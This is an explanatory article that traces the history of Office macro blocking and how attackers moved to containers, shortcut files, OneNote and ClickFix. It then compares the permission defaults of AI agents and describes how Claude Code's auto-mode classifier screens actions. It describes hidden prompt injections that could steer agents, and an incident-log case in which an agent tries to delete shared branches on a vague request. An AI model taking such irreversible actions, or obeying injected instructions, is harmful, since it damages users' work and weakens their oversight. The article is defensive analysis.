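According to Microsoft's guide, the block works only in Office on Windows, not on Macs, phones, tablets or the web. Microsoft said in February 2022 that it would also bring the change to Office 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2021 at a later date, but its guide lists dates only for the update channels.

Office kept running macros in files that a user had already trusted. If someone had clicked "Enable Content" in a malicious workbook in 2021 and reopened it in 2023, Office would run its macros without showing the red bar. The exemption was useful for legitimate files because it kept the new default from breaking every old spreadsheet at once. People ran into the block mainly when they received new files.

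*That didn't last! Microsoft turns off the Office security* (Ducklin, 2022) called the February plan a small step for reasons like these, and noted the irony that a change a cynic might have called too little, too late had turned out to be "too much, too soon." Both descriptions are fair, because the block removed one button, on one operating system, for files with one kind of label, and still upset enough people that Microsoft withdrew it. Attackers had known since February that they would need other ways to deliver their code, and any file that reached a victim without a Mark of the Web still opened with the old button.

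## 2022–2026: what attackers did after the block, and what the figures show

Within about a year of Microsoft's announcement, criminals had largely stopped emailing macros. The best-known figures come from Proofpoint, which sells email security to organisations. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Proofpoint saw almost 700 campaigns with VBA macros in 2021 and nearly as many with XLM macros. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) reports that macro attachments of both kinds fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Computer Weekly (2023) wrote that, nearly six months into the year, macros had barely appeared in any campaign Proofpoint had observed in 2023.

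Proofpoint's *Phishing and URL-based threats* defines a campaign as a set of related activity over a limited period that the company's researchers have analysed. Campaigns are only a subset of the threats Proofpoint sees, and it counts each one once, whatever its size. The figures therefore do not show how many people received macros or how many computers the attackers infected.

Proofpoint also has a commercial interest, because it sells email security and benefits if customers believe that attackers keep finding new methods. Its figures on new methods therefore need more caution than its figures on the decline of macros. IBM (2024), whose X-Force team tracks malicious spam, also found a decline when it counted emails instead of campaigns. It found 93% fewer emails with VBA documents in 2023 than in 2022, and almost none after late March.

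### Disk images and shortcut files

Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite* (2022) gives the monthly numbers of campaigns behind some of Proofpoint's percentages.

| What the campaign used | October 2021 | June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| VBA macros | Just under 70 | Just over 21 |
| Container files | About 70 | Nearly 200 |
| Shortcut files | Fewer than 10 | Just over 70 |

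Container files hold other files. They include archives such as .zip and .rar, and disk images, which Windows opens as if they were discs. Containers helped attackers in 2022 because a downloaded container received a Mark of the Web but the files inside often did not, so a macro document from a disk image still opened with the old "Enable Content" button. Many attackers stopped using Office altogether and put a program in the container, or a Windows shortcut, the kind of small file that opens a program from the desktop but can also run a command.

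Proofpoint says that campaigns with shortcut files rose by 1,675% to just over 70, which implies there were about four in October 2021. The percentage is large because the starting number was small. The company had expected attackers to favour Excel add-ins, but their use increased only slightly.

October 2021 was a fairly typical starting month. Almost 700 VBA campaigns in a year is an average of about 58 a month, and the fall from that average to June would still be about 64%.

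### Whether the block caused the fall

Most of this fall had already happened by late July 2022, and until then ordinary users had had the block for only about three weeks, in June. The headline of The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* (2022) is therefore misleading, although the article's text dates the fall from Microsoft's decision. Microsoft declined to comment on the figures.

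Sherrod DeGrippo, Proofpoint's vice-president of threat research, told Computer Weekly that attackers started looking for ways around the block when Microsoft announced it. That makes sense for a business that depends on one method that will soon stop working. DeGrippo also saw no notable effect from Microsoft's reversal in July. Criminals who already had a replacement had little reason to return to macros for a month.

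The monthly pattern only partly fits this explanation. VBA campaigns rose slightly in March and April 2022, soon after the February announcement, and fell in May and June. Proofpoint could not attribute the rise to a single group. Some criminals may have used macros heavily while they still could, but the figures would fit equally well if attackers ignored the announcement until the block reached the preview version of Office in April.

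The earlier change to XLM macros accounts for part of the fall, since the 66% figure combines XLM and VBA macros. Microsoft began turning XLM macros off by default in late 2021, so they were actually blocked during most of Proofpoint's period. *Changing Criminal Tactics in Response to Microsoft’s Blocking of Internet Macros* (2022), an alert from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, says the new tactics were "almost certainly" a response to the change to Excel 4.0 (XLM) macros, though its summary links the same tactics to the VBA block. The XLM change also cannot directly explain why VBA campaigns fell from nearly 70 to 21.

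A few large criminal groups can change these numbers substantially. Proofpoint says XLM campaigns jumped in March 2022, probably because the group that distributes Emotet became busier. Emotet's activity fell in April, and the group began trying other file types. ITPro's *Microsoft's secure VBA macro rules already being bypassed by hackers* describes one of these trials, in which emails with subject lines such as "Salary" linked to an archive of malicious Excel add-ins.

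But the change went well beyond Emotet. At least ten of the groups Proofpoint tracks started using shortcut files after February 2022. Of the 15 that used disk images between October and June, more than half started after January. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* observes that one group tends to adopt a technique and others copy it within weeks or months. If that happened here, a single group's reaction to Microsoft's announcement could have led many others to change technique.

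Sophos' *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images* more cautiously than Proofpoint calls the macro block "one explanation" for the increase in archives. The best evidence that it was the main one is what attackers replaced macros with. Office's new rule depended on the Mark of the Web, and attackers moved to files that removed it. Containers were useful for other reasons too, since attackers were already using them in about 70 campaigns a month in October 2021, but nothing else in these accounts explains why that number nearly tripled in eight months.

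Microsoft's two changes to macros therefore probably caused most of the fall. For VBA, much of the effect seems to have come from attackers expecting the block. Macros had also become rare between 2006 and 2014, while Office's default was getting weaker, so their disappearance alone would not prove that the block worked.

### Fixes for disk images and OneNote

In November 2022 Microsoft changed Windows so that files inside a downloaded disk image also received the Mark of the Web. Vumetric's *Microsoft fixes MoTW zero-day used to drop malware via ISO files* (2022) called this a massive blow to malware distributors. CrowdStrike's *QakBot eCrime Campaign Leverages Microsoft OneNote Attachments* reports that criminals began using fewer disk images shortly afterwards. By 2023 the two main disk image formats made up only 3% and 1.39% of the containers and archives in IBM's data on malicious spam.

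IBM attributes the decline to mail filters instead. Hardly anyone emails disk images for legitimate purposes, so once attackers had made them common, filters could treat nearly all of them as suspicious. CrowdStrike's comparison covers likely malicious files submitted to a public collection from October 2022 to February 2023. It starts only a month before the fix, too late to show whether the decline had already begun. Both explanations could be right.

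Filters could not treat .zip files in the same way, because people send them for ordinary work. Zip files made up 54% of the malicious archives IBM saw in 2023. The Irish alert also warned in June 2022 that some programs that open archives did not pass the label on to the files inside.

OneNote, the note-taking program in Office, was the next to become popular with attackers. Users can embed files in its pages, and attackers hid malicious ones behind a picture of a button or a message telling readers to double-click. TechRadar's *Malicious use of Microsoft OneNote documents on the rise* reports that Proofpoint found six such campaigns in December 2022 and more than 50 in January 2023. The total passed 120 within a few months, according to CISO2CISO.

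OneNote suited attackers because Microsoft had not restricted it the way it had restricted Outlook. Since the 2000 update, Outlook had refused to open the most dangerous types of attachment. But it let OneNote files through, and OneNote would open those same dangerous types from a page if the user clicked OK on a warning.

OneNote began blocking embedded files with extensions on Outlook's list of dangerous file types on 1 May 2023 in the main update channel, according to Microsoft's *OneNote blocks embedded files that have dangerous extensions*. HKCERT's *Microsoft OneNote will block 120 dangerous file extensions* puts the list at 120 extensions; it had 38 in June 2000. Organisations on the slowest standard schedule waited until January 2024, and the change did not cover OneNote on Macs, phones or the web. Administrators could allow particular file types only with the enterprise edition of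 Microsoft 365 Apps.

This was still the default in September 2026, for home users as well as companies. The dialog tells users that their administrator has blocked the file type, so Microsoft's *OneNote automatically blocks harmful files* reassures home users who don't have an administrator. Anyone who is sure that a file is safe can save it to the computer and open it there. Outlook's weak patch of 1999 allowed the same workaround. The extra step gives more protection now, because antivirus software or Smart App Control, a Windows feature that blocks untrusted programs, may stop the file when the user saves or opens it.

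IBM credits this block with ending the OneNote campaigns, but it had seen very little OneNote activity since March, and the block didn't reach the main channel until May. Attackers may again have switched methods before the block, because Microsoft had announced its plans. Companies may also have been filtering OneNote attachments, as CrowdStrike had advised.

HTML smuggling, in which an attached web page contains a hidden malicious file, also declined at about the same time, without any new default from Microsoft. It fell by 96% in IBM's 2023 figures, which IBM attributes to improved detection by security software. A decline in a malware method that follows a new default therefore isn't always a result of it.

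IBM found that the larger groups switched to links, either in the email itself or in an attached PDF. Companies could not block every email with a link or a PDF, because too much legitimate mail contains them. Other criminals returned to exploits. The most common one in IBM's spam data for 2023 used an Office bug that Microsoft had patched in November 2017, so it worked only on computers without that update.

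In 2024, IBM was still advising organisations to make Windows open JavaScript and VBScript files in Notepad. This implies that Windows still ran these files by default when someone double-clicked them, as it had in 2000, when the ILOVEYOU worm spread. Outlook blocked scripts attached directly to an email, but not scripts that someone downloaded from a link.

### ClickFix

In a ClickFix attack, a web page persuades people to run the attacker's command themselves. In the usual form, which Netskope's *ClickFix* describes, the page shows a fake error message, browser update or check that the visitor is human, then tells the visitor to copy a command and paste it into a part of the system that runs commands. Since late 2024, ClickFix has been a leading way to deliver programs that steal passwords and other data.

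ClickFix avoids nearly every change Microsoft had made since 2000. It needs no email attachment that Outlook could block and no macro that Office could block, and text copied from a website doesn't carry a Mark of the Web. Microsoft's *MDDR 2025 Government Executive Summary* (2025) says that ClickFix bypasses traditional phishing protections because users execute the code themselves.

The highest figure for ClickFix's use comes from Defender Experts, a Microsoft security service for businesses. ClickFix accounted for 47% of the service's initial-access cases in 2025, according to The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026). *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique* (Palmer, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company ReliaQuest also found it to be the leading method and warned of a surge in its use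 against both Windows and Mac users. In October 2026, Netskope still ranked ClickFix first among the threats it tracks, though ClickFix was 31% less common than in the previous period.

The 47% is a share of only one service's cases. Microsoft's incident response team, which investigates serious breaches, published quite different figures in the company's annual report (Microsoft, 2025). In the 2025 financial year, attackers got in through social engineering in 10% of the team's cases, up from 8% the year before, and through phishing in 6%, down from 8%. In another 20%, the team could not identify how they got in. The service and the incident response team handle different kinds of case and may classify the same trick differently. The web summary of the following year's report (Microsoft, 2026) lists ClickFix among the heavily exploited ways in.

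A macro document needed a click or two, such as on "Enable Content", but ClickFix victims have to copy a command, open another part of the system, paste the command and run it. Presumably fewer people complete these steps, although none of these sources gives a completion rate. But criminals can make up for a low rate by reaching more people, and the 17,000 web addresses in The Hacker News' title suggest that they do. The browser studies of the 2010s also found that most people who started to click past a warning finished the remaining steps. People who believe that a page is checking for robots may likewise finish following its instructions once they start.

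Defences against ClickFix are at about the stage Office reached in 1997. The Hacker News' *Google Chrome Adds ClickFix Warnings to Stop Users From Running Malicious Commands* (2026) reports that Chrome now warns people before they run such a command, but only in Enhanced Protection mode. Dormann's argument about macros seems to apply here too, because most office workers never need to paste a command into Windows but nearly all of them can.

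### Displacement or reduction

Some of the evidence suggests that the macro block only moved attacks elsewhere. Between October 2021 and June 2022, the monthly number of campaigns with container files rose by about 125, while the number with macros fell by roughly 90, if XLM campaigns were about as common as VBA ones in October 2021, as they were over the whole year. The two groups overlap because some containers held macro documents, but Proofpoint's figures show no sign that attackers were less active.

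Attackers also still use older methods. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Photo ZIP campaign targeting hospitality industry delivers Node.js implant* described attackers targeting hotels with shortcut files that were named like photographs, many of them inside .zip archives. Petri's *Microsoft Patches Widely Exploited Windows LNK Zero-Day Vulnerability* reports that attackers had long exploited a flaw in such files before Microsoft fixed it in November 2025. Attackers still use Word documents too, but without macros. In June 2026, Word documents carried 40% of the phishing attacks that used QR codes, which lead to a fake website when the victim scans them.

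The main evidence for a real reduction comes from email. Microsoft's quarterly report *Email threat landscape* (2026) found that malware made up only 4–6% of attacks with a malicious attachment or similar payload between April and June 2026. Microsoft describes this as part of a long decline. Attachments that were programs fell to their lowest monthly volume in June. Opening an email attachment is probably less likely to infect a computer than it was in 2021.

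The other 94–96% of those attacks tried to steal passwords. A criminal who can log in to an employee's work email may not need malware on that employee's computer, so some of the decline in malware is probably displacement too. Attackers also used other channels, and by the end of June, malicious calls over Microsoft Teams were at nearly ten times their mid-2025 level.

There is better evidence that attacks began to take more work. Criminals had used macros from about 2014 to 2022 with few changes. Disk images lasted roughly a year as a leading method, and OneNote about three months. Each switch required new tools and tests, and the new attacks were often more complicated. IBM describes a campaign from December 2023 that went through a redirecting link, a service that sorted visitors and four files before it installed anything. In the passage CISO2CISO quotes, Proofpoint doubted that any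 later technique would have "the same staying power" as macros.

The block made more work for some criminals than for others. Proofpoint says that some of the more sophisticated groups have the time and resources to develop and test new methods. Others could wait and copy those methods or buy them. CrowdStrike found tools for making malicious OneNote files on sale in criminal forums within weeks of the first large campaigns. A new default may therefore force the leading groups to spend months developing a workaround that other criminals can then buy as a kit.

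A recent phishing case suggests that attackers do not always adapt immediately. In March 2026 Microsoft disrupted Tycoon2FA, a service that rented out phishing tools. By June, phishing linked to it was 92% below its average for late 2025, and no single service had replaced it. Phishing pages behind a CAPTCHA, a speciality of Tycoon2FA's customers, had fallen by more than 81% since March. But some of the reduction lasted only a few months. The third-quarter edition of Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that CAPTCHA-protected phishing pages recovered and that email phishing as a whole rose sharply at the end of September.

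The evidence that the macro block made attackers' work harder is much stronger than the evidence that it reduced the number of victims. None of these sources counts infections before and after the block. Microsoft was in a good position to measure the effect, because its staggered rollout left some companies without the block for almost six months after others had it. It could have compared how many computers in each group became infected by any method. The companies on the slow schedule were probably more cautious in other ways, so Microsoft would have had to adjust for that. It does not seem to have published such a comparison.

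## 2025–2026: consumer agents that are off by default or ask first

Office at first ran macros silently, and Microsoft didn't block those from the internet until 2022. Most companies that released consumer AI agents in 2025 and 2026 started with stricter defaults. Their agents wait until someone turns them on, connects an account or gives them a task, and they ask before at least some risky actions. The agents differ mainly in how much one approval covers and how long it lasts.

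### Windows opens six folders, then asks

In mid-November 2025 Microsoft began giving Windows 11 testers an agent called Copilot Actions, which clicks, types and scrolls through a person's apps to do jobs such as sorting files or sending email. It works in a separate Windows session under its own account, a boundary Office macros never had. Microsoft says the separate account lets Windows limit what the agent can reach and distinguish its actions from the user's.

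The feature was off by default, but once an administrator turned it on, it was on for everyone who used the computer. Microsoft advised that only people who understood the security implications should enable it, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature*. Microsoft warned that prompt injection could make an agent send out data or install malware.

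The feature was off by default, but turning it on gave agents access to personal files by default. Windows Latest turned it on in November and found that agents could read and write in the user's personal folders, which Microsoft lists as Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Someone who wanted an agent to tidy up Downloads therefore had to open the other five folders too, and could close them only by turning the whole feature off. Agents could also use any app installed for all users of the machine. Windows Latest's heading that Windows lets agents into these folders "by default" was true only for people who had already turned the feature on.

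This arrangement was hard to reconcile with the principles on the same help page, where Microsoft wrote that users approve all requests for their data and that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound." In November, one click by an administrator applied to every agent, every user of the computer and all six folders for as long as the feature stayed on.

Microsoft updated the page on 5 December. In newer preview versions, Windows asked for consent when an agent requested files in the six folders, and each agent had a settings page with the choices "Allow Always", "Ask every time" and "Never allow". "Allow Always" gives only that agent access to the folders whenever it needs them. The user's choice still applies to all six folders together, and Microsoft describes no way to let an agent read files without also letting it change them. Windows also began asking before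 an agent could use a connector, which is software that links the agent to an app or a system tool.

Public criticism does not clearly explain this change, because it was about the direction of Windows in general. According to Windows Latest, users had objected in large numbers when Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, described an "agentic" future for the system, and more joined in after he closed the replies. Davuluri responded by promising to fix inconsistent dialogs and improve Windows for experienced users and developers, which has little to do with folder permissions.

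Microsoft does not mention criticism either. In its note on the December update, it gives support for connectors as the reason, and it promises more detailed controls before general release. The November and December updates were only 18 days apart, which is little time to design, build and test a consent dialog and a settings page for each agent. Microsoft had probably planned the prompts already, though the complaints may have sped them up.

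Microsoft took about two years to move Office from running macros silently to warning about them. It made a comparable change in Windows in under three weeks, but this was much easier because only testers had the feature and hardly anyone's work could have depended on the folders being open. In December 2025 the feature was still a preview with no announced release date, and Microsoft had promised further controls, so the details may well have changed since.

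### OpenAI's dots

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, agents in ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that each dot has its own cloud computer, which the user can open at any time to see what the dot is doing. More than 4,000 apps are available through OpenAI's plugins, but a dot can reach only those the user has connected, and it needs permission to work on the user's laptop.

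Keeping a dot off the laptop by default protects the files stored there. It gives less protection to someone whose email, calendar and documents are all online, because a dot is not much use until its owner connects some of those accounts.

A dot's permissions also depend on who started the work. When nobody has given it a task, it looks for ways to help, but its connections are then read-only, so it cannot send messages or change anything in the connected apps. When one early tester forgot to bill a publication, the tester's dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for approval before sending it.

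The read-only rule limits immediate damage, but an agent can still encounter prompt injection while reading. An instruction hidden in an email could influence a dot later, when it has a task and can act.

A dot's actions have to pass an automated check called auto-review if they could affect the user's accounts or share information. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes Custom Rules, which let users set their own preferences for what a dot does. A dot's defaults therefore combine prompts with an automated check, much as Anthropic's auto mode does for programmers.

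On 2 December OpenAI opened dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers and let the dots sign in to websites with the user's saved logins. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) describes the steps.

1. The dot asks to sign in to a website.
2. The user checks the address and approves a saved login. If the login comes from the password manager 1Password, OpenAI says that the model does not see the password.
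3. The dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies.

The user approves only the second step. That resembles "Enable Content" in Office, where one click covered everything in the file, except that auto-review still reviews the riskier actions. The approval expires when the website signs the user out, which can take weeks on some sites. OpenAI says its protections against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the risk but don't remove it.

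Apps connected to ChatGPT have their own permission settings. OpenAI lists "Always ask", which makes ChatGPT prompt the user before it reads anything or makes a change, and "Allow read actions", which lets it read without asking. In a managed workspace, the organisation's policy may determine the prompts instead.

ChatGPT's desktop app can edit files and run commands on the user's computer. According to OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its page on permissions, the app by default works freely inside the current workspace but asks before it uses the internet or goes outside the workspace. There are two looser modes, one in which auto-review answers these requests and one with full access. Neither appears in the permissions menu until the user enables it in the app's settings, and the user must then select it separately, so a single careless click can't turn on full access.

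### Browser agents and Muse

A browser agent reads web pages written by strangers, often while the user is logged in to a bank or email account. In December 2025, Google's security team described the defaults for Chrome's agent. The agent would ask before opening certain sensitive sites, such as banking or medical sites, and before signing in with a saved password. For purchases, payments and messages, it would either ask permission first or have the user complete the step. It would not ask before ordinary clicks and scrolling.

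Anthropic had chosen similar defaults for the test version of Claude for Chrome in August 2025. Users granted or withdrew access one website at a time, and Claude asked before publishing content, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic also blocked some kinds of site entirely, including financial services.

Meta released its agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Riley reports that Muse also runs on its own computer in the cloud and that most of what people use it for is free. Its Mac app can access much more if the user agrees. In *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (Tsai, 2026), the Mac developer Jeff Johnson describes a recording of the app's first run, in which it opens the Full Disk Access page of the Mac's settings. This permission covers nearly all the data on the computer, including mail, messages and browsing history. The app cannot turn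 it on, so the user must do so by hand.

| Agent | As of | Starting position | What needs the user's approval | What one approval covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows agents (preview) | December 2025 | Off until an administrator turns the feature on | Access to six personal folders; use of connectors | With "Allow Always", all six folders for that agent |
| Dots | December 2026 | No access to an app until the user connects it | Work on the user's laptop; signing in with a saved login | For a login, the website until the session ends |
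| ChatGPT desktop app | December 2026 | Can read and edit files in its workspace | Using the internet; going beyond the workspace | Depends on the request; full access is a separate mode |
| Muse on a Mac | October 2026 | No access to protected data such as Messages | Full Disk Access | Nearly all data on the Mac, until the user withdraws it |
| Chrome's agent (Google) | December 2025 | Acts when the user gives it a task | Sensitive sites, saved passwords, purchases, messages | The site, sign-in or action in question |
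| Claude for Chrome (test version) | August 2025 | No access to a website until the user grants it | Access to each site; publishing, buying, sharing personal data | For site access, that site until the user withdraws it |

None of these agents starts with free access to everything its user owns, but several offer a permission that grants nearly that much. The prompts for this permission matter a great deal, and on the Mac, Apple designs them.

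### Apple and Full Disk Access

Apple introduced Full Disk Access about eight years ago, mainly so that backup programs could copy files that macOS otherwise protects. On 2 October 2026 it announced that it would add controls to require "very explicit user action" before this access could be granted. One reason it gave was that the risks would grow substantially as AI agents became more capable and autonomous. Three days later, *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (Pogorelec, 2026) noted that Apple had given neither a date nor any details.

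Many Mac writers suspected that Apple was responding to a specific story. Jason Aten, a journalist at Inc., had reported that Muse read Aten's private messages without permission. Moren (2026), in *Apple is changing Full Disk Access in macOS*, thinks the announcement was probably a response to that story but calls the story confusing. Johnson argued that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access, because Muse could not have opened the Messages database without it unless macOS had a serious unknown flaw. Tsai, who also develops Mac software, thinks Aten either forgot granting it or did not understand what it meant.

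If Tsai is right, Muse did have permission, which is more troubling for Apple than a bug would have been. The user had switched on the access by hand in the system settings, which takes more work than clicking "Enable Content", and still did not know what the agent could read.

Tsai blames the design of the permission. Apps could not request Full Disk Access through a standard dialog, so developers wrote their own instructions, and users mostly read those instead of Apple's explanation. The permission was also all or nothing. Tsai's spam filter needs the user's mail but not their messages or browsing history, yet it had to request access to everything. Because so many respectable programs did the same, users learned to regard the request as normal.

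Developers' first reactions were wary. Dave Nanian, who makes the backup program SuperDuper, called the announcement "ominous news for backup programs." The writer John Gruber worried about having to authorise trusted apps every time they did something. Others feared that Apple would restrict competitors' agents while exempting its own assistant, Siri.

The controls appeared on 16 November in the second test version of macOS 27.3. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes how a user now grants the permission.

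1. The user opens the Full Disk Access settings, clicks the plus button and finds the app on the disk.
2. A dialog appears whose default button is "Choose Folders". It lets the user pick the protected folders that the app may reach.
3. To grant everything, the user has to click "Bypass System Protections" instead, and then a red OK button for each type of data.
4. Only then does the button for turning on Full Disk Access become active. The user clicks it, enters a password and confirms once more.

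A red stop sign stays next to the app in the settings afterwards. The menu bar also permanently lists the apps with this access, according to Viticci (2026) in *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*. Apple also split up a related permission that lets one app control others. Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, quotes a report that users will be able to let an automation tool control Mail, for example, but not Messages.

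Apple avoided some of the damage that Microsoft did with its Outlook update in 2000. It left existing permissions in force, and it lets makers of backup programs and assistive technology apply to keep the earlier process for new installations. But because existing permissions remain in force, anyone who gave Muse Full Disk Access without understanding it will see no new dialog. Office likewise exempted files that users had already trusted.

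The number of extra clicks may matter less than it seems, since most people in the browser studies who started to click past Firefox's warning went on to finish. The default button is the more promising change because it offers people who want to use an agent something narrower than full access. Previously, they had to grant full access or lose the feature. Viticci expects experienced users to click "happily" through the warnings, while more cautious people may now install agents from Meta or OpenAI that they would otherwise have avoided.

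Tsai quoted mixed reactions in November. Nanian was relieved that SuperDuper still seemed to work, and Gruber called the design "very considered." Tsai remained critical because an app still could not specify which folders it needed or check which ones it was allowed to access. Apple advised unsure users to contact the developer. Tsai also wanted a read-only option, which Windows lacked too. Another developer, Kevin Grant, doubted that apps would handle every combination of folders a user might allow.

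Apple seems to have fixed part of this in the third beta of macOS 27.3. *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026) reports that apps can now request access to specific sensitive folders. *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access* (Levytam, 2026) reports that the prompts show how many emails or messages an app could reach. A figure such as 40,000 emails gives people something specific to consider, which the Office 97 dialog never did.

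In early December 2026 these changes were still in testing and had not reached ordinary Mac users. Viticci points out that Apple's own Siri AI has comparable access to a user's data but does not go through the same dialogs or appear in the list of apps with Full Disk Access. Users who rely on that list to see which agents can read everything will therefore miss Siri. Even if Apple has good reasons to trust its own software more than Meta's, an attacker could use a malicious email to try to mislead Siri as well as Meta's assistant.

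### Complaints about too much access and too many prompts

Sohail (2026), in *ChatGPT’s Mac App Update Made The AI Agent Provide An Entire List*, describes a Mac user who, like Aten, was surprised by what an agent could see. The user was alarmed in July when ChatGPT listed local files and their locations, apparently without permission. The campaign group Privacy International raises a broader objection in *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, which examines OpenAI's early assurance to users of its agents that "you're always in control" and warns that the data such tools collect could become a target for exploitation.

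Other people complained about prompts. Ben Lovejoy of 9to5Mac urged Apple not to repeat its approach to screen recording in an earlier version of macOS, which made users confirm the permission every week and after every restart. In an August 2026 post on a forum for Mac administrators, *New popups to manage, macos 27 beta 5 device control*, dmccluskey (2026) complained that Apple had added new permission prompts late in testing and that there seemed to be no way to manage them centrally. Outlook administrators had wanted similar central control over prompts in 2000.

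There is little evidence for the claim, sometimes made, that early testers of dots complained about repeated permission requests. After several days of testing, Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, reports "frequent issues with permissions and dropped messages", along with trouble connecting to the browser. The permission issues could have been too many prompts, but they could equally have been the dot losing access it already had. Shipper recommended waiting a week or two for OpenAI to fix the bugs, but had already started using the dot more than any other part of ChatGPT.

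Frequent prompts affect people differently. Moren describes people as besieged by permission dialogs, but reports becoming more careful because of years of detailed requests on Apple's devices. Moren used to approve most requests, but now refuses unless the reason is clear and turns permissions on later if something doesn't work. Moren admits to being far from the average user. Nearly everyone else quoted here is also unrepresentative, being a journalist, developer or administrator, so their complaints cannot show how most people respond to these prompts.

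### The EU's rule on default settings

Microsoft, OpenAI and Apple chose these defaults themselves. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, will limit that freedom. It requires manufacturers to sell products with digital elements in a "secure by default configuration" and to let users reset them to their original state. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise only for a product made specially for that customer. As adopted, these requirements apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026.

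The Act covers software as well as devices, so Windows, macOS, Chrome and the desktop apps for ChatGPT and Muse should fall within it. Agents that run in the cloud are a harder case. The Act includes a manufacturer's remote data processing if the product could not perform one of its functions without that processing. A dot used through the ChatGPT app on a phone or computer probably meets that test. A service that people reach only through a website generally does not count as a product under the Act, although other EU security rules may apply to it.

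Products on the market before the deadline have to meet the requirement only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards. Agents change so often that this exception may not protect their makers for long.

How the rule would apply to an agent is less clear. The Act does not specify whether a secure default means a feature that is off, a prompt before each action or an automated check, and it ties the requirement to the manufacturer's own risk assessment. Microsoft could have argued in November 2025 that its agent feature was secure by default because it was switched off. A regulator might have replied that the agent's access to six folders was also a default.

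## 2026: an automated check replaces the user's approval

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for subscribers on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A classifier now made most of the decisions that users had made by answering permission prompts. Microsoft had eventually blocked macros after people clicked through the warnings about them. Anthropic had a similar problem with its prompts but could not just block commands, because the agent has to run them to do its job. Whether auto mode is stricter or looser than the prompts it replaced depends on how carefully users had been answering them.

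Auto mode was less than five months old when it became the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) dates the first preview to 24 March and the general release to 10 July. Anthropic announced the new default a week in advance, and Hall (2026) reported the switch in *PSA* on the day it happened. Enterprise customers and people who used Claude Code through an API kept the prompts at first, to give administrators time to review the change. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Scripted runs and a configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still started in Manual mode, which asks for approval.

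On 22 October Anthropic announced that, from the following week, auto mode would be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The change extended auto mode to many people who do not write code.

Anthropic says it made the change mainly because people approve prompts by habit and because prompts keep the agent from working for long on its own. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Among business customers, people who used auto mode also produced about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. They had chosen auto mode themselves, so they may already have been heavier users. Anthropic sells this kind of long-running work, so it has a commercial reason to remove prompts as well as a safety reason.

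### How Claude Code handles one action

In one example from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work within a project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists, in order, the steps Claude Code would now follow to handle such a command.

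1. Permission rules. If the user or an administrator has written a rule that allows the command, forbids it or requires a prompt, Claude Code normally follows the rule. Suppose there is none.
2. Automatic approval. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, with a few exceptions. Deleting branches on a server is neither.
3. Classifier. Everything else goes to the classifier, which first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the same action again, this time reasoning step by step.
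4. Allow or block. If the classifier allows the command, it runs and the user sees no prompt. Here it should block the command, because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.
5. After a block. The agent looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

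Some users had written rules so broad that the most dangerous commands would never have reached the classifier. For instance, a rule that allows any Python program allows nearly anything. Claude Code suspends such rules in auto mode and restores them when the user leaves it. Narrow rules, such as permission to run one set of tests, still apply.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. A separate filter scans those contents and warns the agent if anything looks like a prompt injection. Without the removed text, the classifier sometimes can't determine where the agent got a detail. For example, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the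 classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

By default, the classifier blocks commands that download code and run it immediately, send sensitive data outside, change live systems or overwrite a project's shared history. It allows the agent to install software that the project already lists. Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will block actions that break them. But Claude Code condenses long conversations, and a limit no longer applies if the message that set it is dropped, so a user who needs a guarantee has to write a rule.

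### What approval rates can show

Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In March it reported 93%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people approve individual commands by reflex.

Amazon has nearly the same figure for Kiro, its programming agent. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that in one week Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of its actions in command-line sessions, and users approved 97.1% of the requests.

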